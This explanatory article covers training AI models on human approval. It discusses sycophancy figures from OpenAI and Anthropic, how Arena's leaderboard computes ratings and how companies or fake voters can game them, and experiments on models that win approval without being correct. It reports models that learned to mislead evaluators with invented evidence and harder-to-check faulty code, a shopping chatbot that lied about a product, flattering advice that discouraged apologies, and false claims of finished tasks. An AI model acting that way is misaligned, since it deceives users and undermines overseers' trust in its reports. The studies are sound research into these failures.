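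In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described a more direct remedy. The company scored answers for sycophancy in conversations similar to real ones and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were less common with the standard model than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. Some of this improvement may come from the model learning to satisfy the scoring method, although the drop in real conversations is encouraging.

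OpenAI kept using approval elsewhere in GPT-5, to train the router that chooses which model answers each message. It trains the router on how often users prefer the responses, when they switch models, and whether answers are correct. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an October update on conversations with people in distress. More than 170 mental health experts helped develop the update, which led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards.

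OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of factual errors on cases that users flagged. This use of negative feedback helps the company find possible mistakes, and it can check separately whether the user was right. The card's safety and alignment sections have no heading for sycophancy, though OpenAI may measure it as part of another test.

Anthropic has described a similar use of its own thumbs buttons. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked the company's chatbot, Claude, what to do in their lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back and 9% of the rest.

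The company then created fictional relationship problems with the same kinds of pushback. Claude wrote two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's constitution, its written principles for the model. Anthropic tested the new models on real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, which users had shared through the thumbs buttons. It gave the new models the first part of each conversation as if they had written the earlier replies themselves, which makes it harder to change course. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Much else had changed between the two models, so Anthropic does not claim that the new training caused the improvement.

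Replacing users with an AI grader doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using AI graders whose instructions either emphasized or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 training steps, the versions trained with graders told to emphasize these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause sycophancy, and randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

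They also found that memory may affect sycophancy more than OpenAI could establish in 2025. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Across 14 models, placing a description of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Even a conversation with a different person increased it, while a long piece of unrelated analysis slightly reduced it. A lab that tests its models only on isolated questions could therefore underestimate how much they flatter people who use them every day.

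## Ranking AI models by public vote on Arena

Visitors to Arena compare models from many companies without knowing which is which, while ChatGPT's thumbs buttons collect opinions about one company's models. Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It became a company in 2025, was called LMArena for a time, and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. By June 2026 users had submitted more than 10 million comparisons, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

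### How votes become ratings

A visitor types a request and receives answers from two unnamed models, side by side. The visitor can ask follow-up questions before picking the better answer, calling a tie or saying both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after this vote.

Arena turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula from the first section, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. A 100-point lead means odds of $10^{100/400}$, or about 1.78 to 1, a 64% chance of winning. A 10-point lead means a 51.4% chance, so voters can be almost evenly split between two adjacent models on the leaderboard. Arena counts a tie or a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model.

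The formula also lets Arena compare models that have rarely been matched directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) checked such predictions against 1.8 million votes and found that they underestimate how often the better of two closely related models wins. The larger of two Llama 3 models won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller one, while the prediction based on their results against other models was 60.3%. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, but it matters to a company that wants to know how much better its new version is than the last.

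### What a vote can measure

Someone who asks for an email to a landlord that is firm without being rude can easily say which of two drafts they would rather send, even though the request has no answer key. Arena's users also bring new requests every day, so a developer can't simply train a model on the questions in advance. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is highly critical of Arena but still credits it with filling a gap left by academic multiple-choice tests.

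Votes can also reveal weaknesses that answer-key tests miss. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same starting model, and people compared the results on a voting site modeled on Arena. The chatbot with the best score on a 2026 mathematics competition came eighth with voters. It had learned to reason at length and sometimes used up its word limit before answering. Across the ten chatbots, scores on competition mathematics had no clear relationship with people's preferences. Scores on WildBench, in which an AI judge rates answers to realistic requests, ranked the chatbots in almost the same order as the voters did.

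The ratings depend heavily on who visits the site and what they ask. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee et al., 2026) examined 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 and found that about 30% of the requests concerned programming. More than 1,000 were just greetings such as "hi there", and voters picked a winner in 79% of these, even though the answers often differed little. In another 205, users asked how many r's there are in "strawberry", a well-known trick question for language models. An average over these requests may be of little use to someone choosing a model to help with French contracts.

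### Adjusting for length and formatting

People tend to vote for longer answers with more formatting. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Arena tries to separate this preference from the rest of a model's appeal with a method called style control, which has been the default view of its leaderboard since May 2025. It adds terms for style to the formula:

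$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f \Delta_f)}}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' adjusted strengths. $\Delta_f$ is how much more of a feature $f$ answer A has than answer B, in standard deviations, and $\gamma_f$ is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. Arena counts length, headers, list items and bold passages. It can separate the effect of length from each model's strength because the same model's answers vary in length.

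Suppose model A's answers are always one standard deviation longer than model B's, and A wins 56% of the votes between them. A's unadjusted lead is 42 points. Arena's 2024 estimate of $\gamma$ for length was 0.249, which by itself would give the longer answer a 56% chance of winning, so A's lead after adjusting for length is about zero.

In effect, the adjustment assumes that the extra length was worth nothing. This is reasonable if A pads its answers, but unfair if A explains a step that B leaves out.

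### What wins votes in the French arena

The French government runs a similar site, Compar:IA. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 decisive votes there on answers in French. They measured features of each answer using only what the model had written before the user voted. They estimated how strongly each feature was associated with winning, controlling for the other features and for which model wrote the answer.

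| One standard deviation more of | Change in the odds of winning |
|---|---|
| Varied vocabulary | +16.8% |
| Bold text | +11.0% |
| Length | +8.3% |
| Headers | +6.8% |
| Emoji | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +2.4% |
| Lists | +1.7% (not statistically significant) |

These effects are fairly small for a single vote. An 11% increase in the odds raises an even chance to about 52.6%. The effects are also hard to separate, because long answers tend to contain more bold text and more lists. The figure for bold text was about 20% before the researchers accounted for length and language.

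Small advantages add up over thousands of votes. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses heavy formatting, fell 48 places, while the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. Compar:IA's own leaderboard has a style control that adjusts only for length and formatting. In July 2026, turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

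Adjusting the rankings made them agree less with the Epoch Capabilities Index, even though anyone who expects GPT-5.3 to be the better model will find the adjusted order more believable. The index combines many benchmarks and was the broadest of seven measures of capability, none based on votes, that Zilinskas and colleagues compared with the rankings. Its rank correlation with the unadjusted ranking was 0.72, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation fell to 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and to 0.64 after adjusting for every feature.

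The ranking adjusted for formatting agreed slightly less well with each of the seven measures than the unadjusted ranking, but all the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The comparison with the Epoch index covered only 38 models and did not include GPT-5.3 or the Mistral model. The study therefore provides no good evidence that style control brings a ranking closer to capability, though it doesn't rule out an improvement for the models whose rank changed most.

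### Whether good presentation is a bias

A strong model may organize its answers well because it understands the subject. Adjusting the rankings for organization would then also remove some of the credit for understanding, which would explain why the adjusted rankings agreed no better with other tests. A similar problem arises with stock analysts, whose clear explanations may either be useful or distract from a bad forecast.

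Some of the French results suggest that voters reward formatting when it is useful. Code blocks were associated with 13% higher odds of winning on programming requests and 6% lower odds on writing tasks. Bold text was strongly associated with winning when users asked for advice or a summary, but had no clear association when they asked for a translation, where there is little need for emphasis. The researchers sorted requests into these groups by keywords, so the differences are only suggestive. They also cite a review of 103 studies in which headings and other visual signposts helped people learn.

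Other results look more like bias. In conversations with a single request, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had about 16% higher odds of winning. In longer conversations, this advantage was only 3%, while the advantage of varied vocabulary hardly changed. Voters may rely on appearance until they have seen more of what a model can do. But users chose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways.

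An experiment could settle much of this by showing people the same answer with and without formatting. Until someone runs one on a large scale, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings. That seems right, since a reader who wants a pleasant assistant has different reasons to care about style than one who wants a reliable fact-checker.

### Llama 4 Maverick and private testing

A company can tailor a model to the vote, as Meta did with Maverick, one of its Llama 4 models. When Meta released the models in April 2025, it advertised an Arena rating of 1417 for Maverick, which put it in second place. The rating belonged to an experimental version that Meta had optimized for conversation, which was different from the version people could download.

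Arena responded that Meta should have made this clearer. It tightened its rules and published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. Many of the answers in them were long and full of emoji. Arena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd. The original rating may well have accurately recorded what voters liked, but it was a poor guide to the model that developers could use.

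In a study published later that month, Singh and colleagues analyzed records of about 2 million battles and found that Arena let companies test unreleased models privately and publish only the results they wanted. Meta had tested 27 private variants in one month before the Llama 4 release.

The best of many results tends to be partly due to luck, as with the top stock pickers in *The Wall Street Journal*'s list. If 27 identical models each receive a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average.

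Arena replied that the effect was much smaller in practice, around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes come in. It also said that its policy on private tests had been public since March 2024 and that any company could run them if Arena had capacity. Cohere, where several of the study's authors worked, had tested nine unreleased models that year.

Arena is right that fresh votes remove the luck, but companies that test many variants still have an advantage because some variants are better than others at winning votes. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. Whether this is a benefit depends on what the winning variant does differently. A company that tries 27 styles of answer and keeps the most popular is training on approval, even if it never trains a reward model on votes.

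Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private result and to limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. Arena promised only to mark a model's rating as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after its release, if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel.

### Unequal access to votes

Companies also learn from the requests and votes that their models receive on the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of this data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Arena showed some companies' models to users up to ten times as often as others'. It also stopped showing 205 of 243 public models without announcing it, although its official list of retired models included only 47.

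Arena objected that the study had understated the share of open models, which it put at 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about definitions, because the study counts 41 fully open-source models separately. These have 8.9% of the data, and adding them to the other open models brings the study's figure to 38.6%. Arena acknowledged that it shows the best models more often, which it said makes the site more useful to visitors, and promised to mark retired models clearly.

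Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of Arena data to measure how much it helps. Increasing its share of the training data from zero to 70% raised the win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters.

In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, each AI agent received the 213 to 276 battles its own chatbot had played in the first round of voting, and had three days to improve the chatbot. People then voted on the new versions. Eight of the ten chatbots narrowed their gap to a reference model trained by NVIDIA, and the median gain was 28 points after style control.

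The chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most, going from 207 points behind the reference to 35 behind. Its typical answer grew from 61 tokens (short pieces of text) to 508. Another chatbot gained 98 points without writing longer answers, so the agents must have learned more from the votes than to make answers longer.

The chatbots' scores on capability benchmarks rose only slightly, and the chatbots that gained most with voters were not the ones that gained most on benchmarks. One chatbot became much more willing to help with harmful requests. These results fit the idea that votes and tests reward different improvements, but the agents could also use other data, and ten chatbots are too few to establish a pattern.

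### How easily dishonest voters can move a ranking

New Fortune's analysts had to win over professional investors one by one, but anyone can vote on Arena, so its electorate is larger and easier to join. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, November 2026) used more than 100,000 recorded Arena votes on 55 models to simulate what a dishonest company could achieve by casting insincere votes, choosing requests that suit a particular model, or entering extra models in the ranking.

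Each method could lift some models by 15 to 20 places, and a combination could lift a model by up to 45. Gains of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes, or 2% of the total. These methods can work even when a site's owners are impartial, because each model's rating depends on the results of all the other models.

The researchers used stored data, so they did not have to get past a live site's defenses. A platform can detect some bad votes. Huang and colleagues, for example, kept only 1,291 of the 1,685 votes in their first round, after checks that included whether the voter had enough time to read both answers. Someone who waits before voting could still pass that check, and the study shows that a small number of successful votes may be enough to change which of two similar models ranks higher.

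### Voters' rising standards

Honest voters can also change what a vote means if their standards shift. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), also from November, examines why users so often complain that a chatbot has become worse. It analyzes 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change during that time. If people judged the same two models more harshly over time, the models were unlikely to be the reason.

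For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that had received many votes both early and late in the period, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Chen and colleagues describe the vote with a simple rule. If a voter judges the quality of the two answers to be $q_A$ and $q_B$ and expects at least $r$, the voter rejects both when

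$$\max(q_A, q_B) < r$$

Suppose two answers deserve 6 and 5 out of 10. A voter who expects a 4 picks the first answer, and one who expects a 7 rejects both, even though they agree that the first is better. The votes fit this account, since among people who picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model's share showed no trend.

The rise was nearly as large after the researchers accounted for language, subject and difficulty, so harder requests seem to explain little of it. The researchers also followed individual voters through anonymized network addresses. Among the 24,508 addresses with votes at least a month apart, voting became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers were also harsher from their first vote than earlier newcomers had been, perhaps because they had already used better chatbots elsewhere.

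A typical model on the site from August 2024 would have been expected to beat a typical one from May 2023 about 78% of the time. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end, so someone looking only at this figure would have seen no progress in AI.

Rankings based on comparisons are mostly protected from this drift. A "both are bad" vote counts as half a win for each side, so more of these votes make two models look closer. If the stronger model wins two thirds of decisive votes, its lead falls from 95 points to 83 when the share of decisive votes falls from 80% to 70%.

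Ratings of single answers, such as ChatGPT's thumbs, can shift when users' standards change. A company could then see more thumbs-down for a model it hasn't updated, or train a reward model on old and new ratings that reflect different standards. Chen and colleagues suggest having people regularly judge some models that never change. For each model, they also estimated the general drift from votes on the other models and subtracted it, which reduced the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points to 0.19.

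### Who pays for the rankings

Arena is free for voters. It makes its money from AI Evaluations, a service launched in September 2025 that sells AI laboratories and other businesses detailed analysis of how models perform with Arena's users. *Institutional Investor* has a similar arrangement with the banks whose analysts it ranks.

Arena's annualized revenue (current sales projected over a full year) grew from $30 million around the end of 2025 to $100 million in June 2026. Constantin notes that customers pay by usage, not by subscription, so revenue could fall quickly. In October, Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

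Arena therefore depends on companies that stand to gain a great deal from a high rank. It could favor a customer without altering any votes, because its rules on private testing, how often each model appears and when to retire one all affect the ratings. Singh and colleagues finished their study before the paid service began, so it can't show whether paying customers get better treatment. If Arena published all private test results, as they proposed, outsiders could check this much more easily.

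### From preferences to conduct

Arena no longer relies only on votes. Its Agent Arena ranks models on longer jobs, such as software engineering and financial analysis, that involve using tools over many steps. A user may not be able to judge all of this work from the final message. Arena says it treats each choice of component in the system like a treatment in an experiment and compares the results. The signals include whether the task succeeded, whether the model recovered from errors and whether it made up tools or their results. Arena's help page also lists users' praise and complaints among the signals, so the ranking mixes approval with outcomes.

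In October 2026, Arena released the Alignment Index, which measures bad behavior by models. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), this includes doing things the user didn't ask for, attributing facts or statements to the wrong source, and claiming to have finished a task when they haven't. OpenAI's models took several of the top places in the preliminary ranking. The index is a useful addition to a site built on preferences, because a false claim of success could easily win a vote from someone who doesn't check the work.

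An Arena leaderboard from December 3, 2026 uses no votes. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), Arena selected 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations, on subjects such as fraud and cyberattacks. It gave each request to each of 15 open-weight models five times, in an environment without internet access. The models complied in about 15% of attempts on average, ranging from 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

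Voters would be the wrong judges here, since someone who asked for help with a fraud would presumably prefer the model that gave it. Arena used other AI models to judge whether each attempt had provided real help, so the results depend on how accurate those judgments are.

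## Experiments that measure approval and correctness separately

Arena's votes record which answer people liked, but many requests have no answer key, so it's hard to know how often voters picked a wrong answer over a right one. Researchers can get both an approval score and an outcome score for each answer by asking people to judge answers to questions with known solutions, or to judge advice before and after they learn how it turned out.

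### Convincing wrong answers in reading and programming

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes a model better at a task or only better at convincing people. People judged answers that small models gave before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which.

The reading task used questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. For each question, the model had to pick one of two answers and argue for it. In the programming task, a program counted as correct only if it passed every official test, and each problem had 34 tests on average.

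Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run the code on tests they wrote. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one version of the model on people's judgments of similar answers and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. They didn't have enough human judgments of programs, so they used a weak outcome signal as a proxy for approval, rewarding any program that passed the two simplest official tests. This was meant to imitate the evaluators, who wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

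| | Reading, trained on similar judgments | Reading, trained on Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Share of judgments that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points for the model trained on Arena votes. In the first reading case, evaluators did worse than chance.

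Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant text. Afterward, its arguments consistently supported one side and used invented or carefully selected evidence. One faulty program passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote for it but only 26.8% of the official ones. The trained model's faulty programs were also more tangled, which made their mistakes harder to spot by reading the code. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they weren't putting in less effort.

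Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness. These models gave more correct answers, but their approval rose only slightly or fell. The reading model had learned to choose the right answer without learning to explain it, so evaluators often said they were unsure. A developer choosing by approval alone would have picked the models whose correctness hadn't improved.

There is serious doubt about how much of this came from RLHF itself. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. After correcting the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

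The increases in the table are therefore poor evidence of what ordinary RLHF does. The figures from before RLHF are more trustworthy because bugs in that training could not have affected them. Even before RLHF, evaluators who had relevant experience and were paid to be right accepted between 30% and 47% of the wrong answers.

### Rating a purchase before and after the result

Someone who rates a shopping chatbot at the end of a conversation is partly predicting how the purchase will turn out. The chatbot can make that prediction more favorable, and so raise its rating, by exaggerating. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this incentive with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which shows evaluators a simulated result before they give a rating.

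The two kinds of rating correspond to two averages:

$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[U(s)]$$

Here $s$ is a fact about the world, such as whether a television has the feature the customer needs, and $U(s)$ is how well the purchase works out given that fact. The immediate rating uses the customer's beliefs after the conversation, $b$. The hindsight rating uses a separate simulation, $P$, that doesn't take what the chatbot told the customer as input. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the chatbot can't improve its score by lying to the customer about the product.

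In one of the paper's examples, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants the cheapest one. The chatbot can see the following details, but the customer can't.

| Television | Price | Resolution | Score if the customer buys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | 8K | 0.77 |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1, if it lacks 8K |
| C | $1,438 | 8K | 1 |

A purchase that fails the requirement scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. For a suitable purchase, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so television A scores $1{,}438/1{,}860$, or 0.77.

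A chatbot trained on immediate ratings said option B had 8K resolution and was the cheapest choice, so the customer bought it. If the customer is 90% sure this is true, the expected score of the purchase is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$. If the simulation gives B only a 10% chance of having 8K, the expected score is −0.8. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended option C instead. Right after the conversation, a customer might well prefer the chatbot that lied, since B seems to save them $428.

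Liang and colleagues trained their models on feedback from a larger language model playing the customer. With immediate ratings, one model averaged a rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' purchases scored −0.71 on average. With hindsight ratings, given after the customer saw simulated results, purchases scored 0.18. They still scored 0.12 when the small model being trained also simulated the results, which suggests that the simulation doesn't have to be especially accurate.

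*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern on a shopping test. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the highest possible rating, but the model used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims, and it misled customers more often with true but selective statements.

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked one of the chatbots about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted each return as regret.

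| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost useless for telling the chatbots apart, because a gap of 0.05 points could easily be chance with about 100 people in each group. After participants learned the result, the gap reversed and grew to more than a point. Immediate ratings were clearly related to purchase scores for the second chatbot but not for the first. An approval score can therefore be fairly informative about an honest adviser but nearly uninformative about one that has learned to exaggerate.

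The participants were shopping for imaginary products to meet requirements someone else had chosen, so they may have been more trusting than people spending their own money. But they learned the truth within minutes, which rarely happens with real advice.

Hindsight also misses some mistakes, because buyers find out only about what they bought. In another of the paper's examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only a $950 model, although a $770 one also had them. The dishwasher worked as promised, so the customer couldn't tell from using it that they had overpaid by $180.

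Some consequences also take longer to appear. Suppose each period's benefits count for $\gamma$ times as much as those of the period before, and the best and worst results in any one period differ by 1 point. An evaluator who compares two pieces of advice after $n$ periods hasn't yet seen a possible difference of up to

$$\frac{\gamma^{n}}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, this is 9 points after one period, 1.2 after 20 and 0.05 after 50. A buyer can check a television's resolution on the first evening, but someone who followed advice to change careers may need years to tell whether the advice was good.

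### Advice that people like and trust

Personal advice is harder to check because often no fact can settle whether it was good. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, used other people's judgment instead. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post, the community had decided that the user was in the wrong. Eleven AI models sided with the user 51% of the time on average.

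The technology news site The Decoder describes a case in which someone hung their trash on a tree in a park with no trash cans. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in such a conflict and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the community. One of these experiments also varied whether participants believed a human or an AI had written the reply.

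In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

The table shows the effect of sycophantic replies, in points on scales from 1 to 7 (0 to 7 for trust).

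| | Imagined conflict | Imagined conflict, human or AI label | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of asking the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

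Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the imagined conflict. About 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the supportive one.

In the imagined conflicts, people gave higher ratings to advice that contradicted the community's verdict, and that advice made them less likely to apologize. The difference in rated quality was a moderate 9% to 15% across the three experiments, but training on such ratings could amplify it.

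The results for participants' own conflicts are harder to interpret. No one had established who was at fault, and some participants probably had nothing to apologize for. The critical chatbot was also told to disapprove regardless of what the user had done, so it wasn't necessarily the better adviser. The experiment had no neutral version for comparison, and Cheng and colleagues found that people often took supposedly neutral replies as support.

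The study also measured what people said they would do, not whether they repaired the relationship. It does show that participants rated agreement more highly, and that this agreement changed how they saw the conflict. Asking both people in each conflict about their relationship a month later would give better evidence of harm.

### How learning the right answer affects trust

The shopping study varied the timing of people's ratings. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines whether learning the results of earlier advice helps people judge the next piece. Students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for.

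In the first four conversations, the chatbot was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. Only some students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the chatbot always argued against the student's original answer. The table shows how often it changed the student's mind.

| The student's view before the fifth conversation | Chatbot's earlier advice | Students who saw the correct answers | Students who didn't |
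|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Unsure | Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Unsure | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Confident and correct | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who never saw the answers were about as willing to follow a chatbot that had been wrong four times as one that had been right four times. The 10-point gap in the last two rows could be due to chance. Students who saw the answers learned to distrust the chatbot that had been wrong, though 61% of those who were unsure still followed it.

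Students' ratings of how likely they would be to follow the chatbot's advice in real life changed in the same way. Those who saw the answers gave the always-wrong chatbot 2.5 out of 7 and the always-right one 4.1. Those who didn't see the answers gave them 3.9 and 4.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. A company that collected ratings from this second group would learn little about which chatbot to trust.

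Feedback does harm when a reliable adviser makes a mistake. The confident students in the table had the correct answer before the last conversation, in which the chatbot argued for the wrong one. Those who had seen it give good advice four times gave up their correct answer 67% of the time. Approval based on a good record can therefore be right on average but wrong about a particular answer.

The test was demanding because the chatbot was told to be as persuasive as possible and was allowed to make things up. Ordinary chatbots are rarely wrong five times in a row, but Jones and colleagues point out that ordinary users also seldom get such quick and clear feedback. The results of financial or career advice may come late and depend on many other things, and some historical or personal questions never get a definite answer.

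### Expertise, time and visible evidence

People may also judge advice better when they already know something about the subject. Jones and colleagues compared students' first conversations with the chatbot, before it had a track record. On questions where students felt very confident, the chatbot changed the minds of 84% when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. On questions where students were unsure, it was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth.

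Confidence is only a rough guide to expertise, and the students got about half of the 30 questions wrong. Wen and colleagues didn't compare evaluators of different ability, so their study can't show how much better an expert would have done. The research on stock analysts offers some evidence from outside the laboratory that expertise helps, since professional investors, unlike retail investors, could tell good "top picks" from bad ones.

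When students were unsure, talking to the chatbot mainly made them more confident. In the experiment with feedback, their average confidence on the last question rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Asking raters how sure they are would therefore not reliably identify the ones who know the answer.

The time limit probably contributed to evaluators' mistakes in the reading experiment. A passage of 5,000 tokens is around 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, but evaluators had three minutes and used all of them. Groups of three to five people with no time limit set the official answers, so careful human judgment was the standard of correctness. The timed evaluators' mistakes therefore don't show that people are unable to judge such answers.

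Extra time helps only if people use it. Students in the first chatbot experiment could talk for up to five minutes before deciding, but they stopped after 1.2 minutes on average. People who vote on Arena or click thumbs-up aren't paid for being right, so they have even less reason to spend 15 minutes checking an answer.

Visible evidence helps to the extent that it covers what could go wrong. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study could run the code, and they made fewer mistakes than the readers did, though the tasks were too different for a fair comparison. The programmers' own tests still missed errors that the official tests caught. The dishwasher buyer had good evidence about one product but none about the cheaper alternative.

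The way researchers ask for approval also affects the result. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) asked people to judge a human's and an AI's comments on language that demeans disabled people. They agreed with the human and the AI about equally often when they judged one sentence at a time. When asked which they preferred overall, 43.9% chose the AI and 23.4% chose the human, perhaps because the AI's comments were more coherent or better formatted. Narrow questions about each claim may therefore measure accuracy better than a single overall vote.

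Labels naming a source can change approval without making it more accurate. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how people judge faulty arguments, overall ratings averaged 3.90 when the label named a human source and 3.14 when it named an AI. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues that varied the label, participants rated the quality of identical replies 0.64 points higher when they thought a person had written them. But the label did not clearly change how much the replies affected participants' views of the conflict.

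## Scoring AI models on checked answers and real events

A stock analyst builds a record of accuracy as companies report their earnings. A language model can build one too if its forecasts are checked against what happens. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used such results as a training reward in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*.

The questions came from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on real events. A share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies about a 60% chance that it will happen.

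### How the forecasting model learned

The researchers started with 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. For each, they picked a random date before the market's scheduled close and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model was fairly small, with 14 billion adjustable numbers. It reasoned in writing, then stated a probability $\hat{p}$ and received the reward

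$$R = -(\hat{p} - y)^2$$

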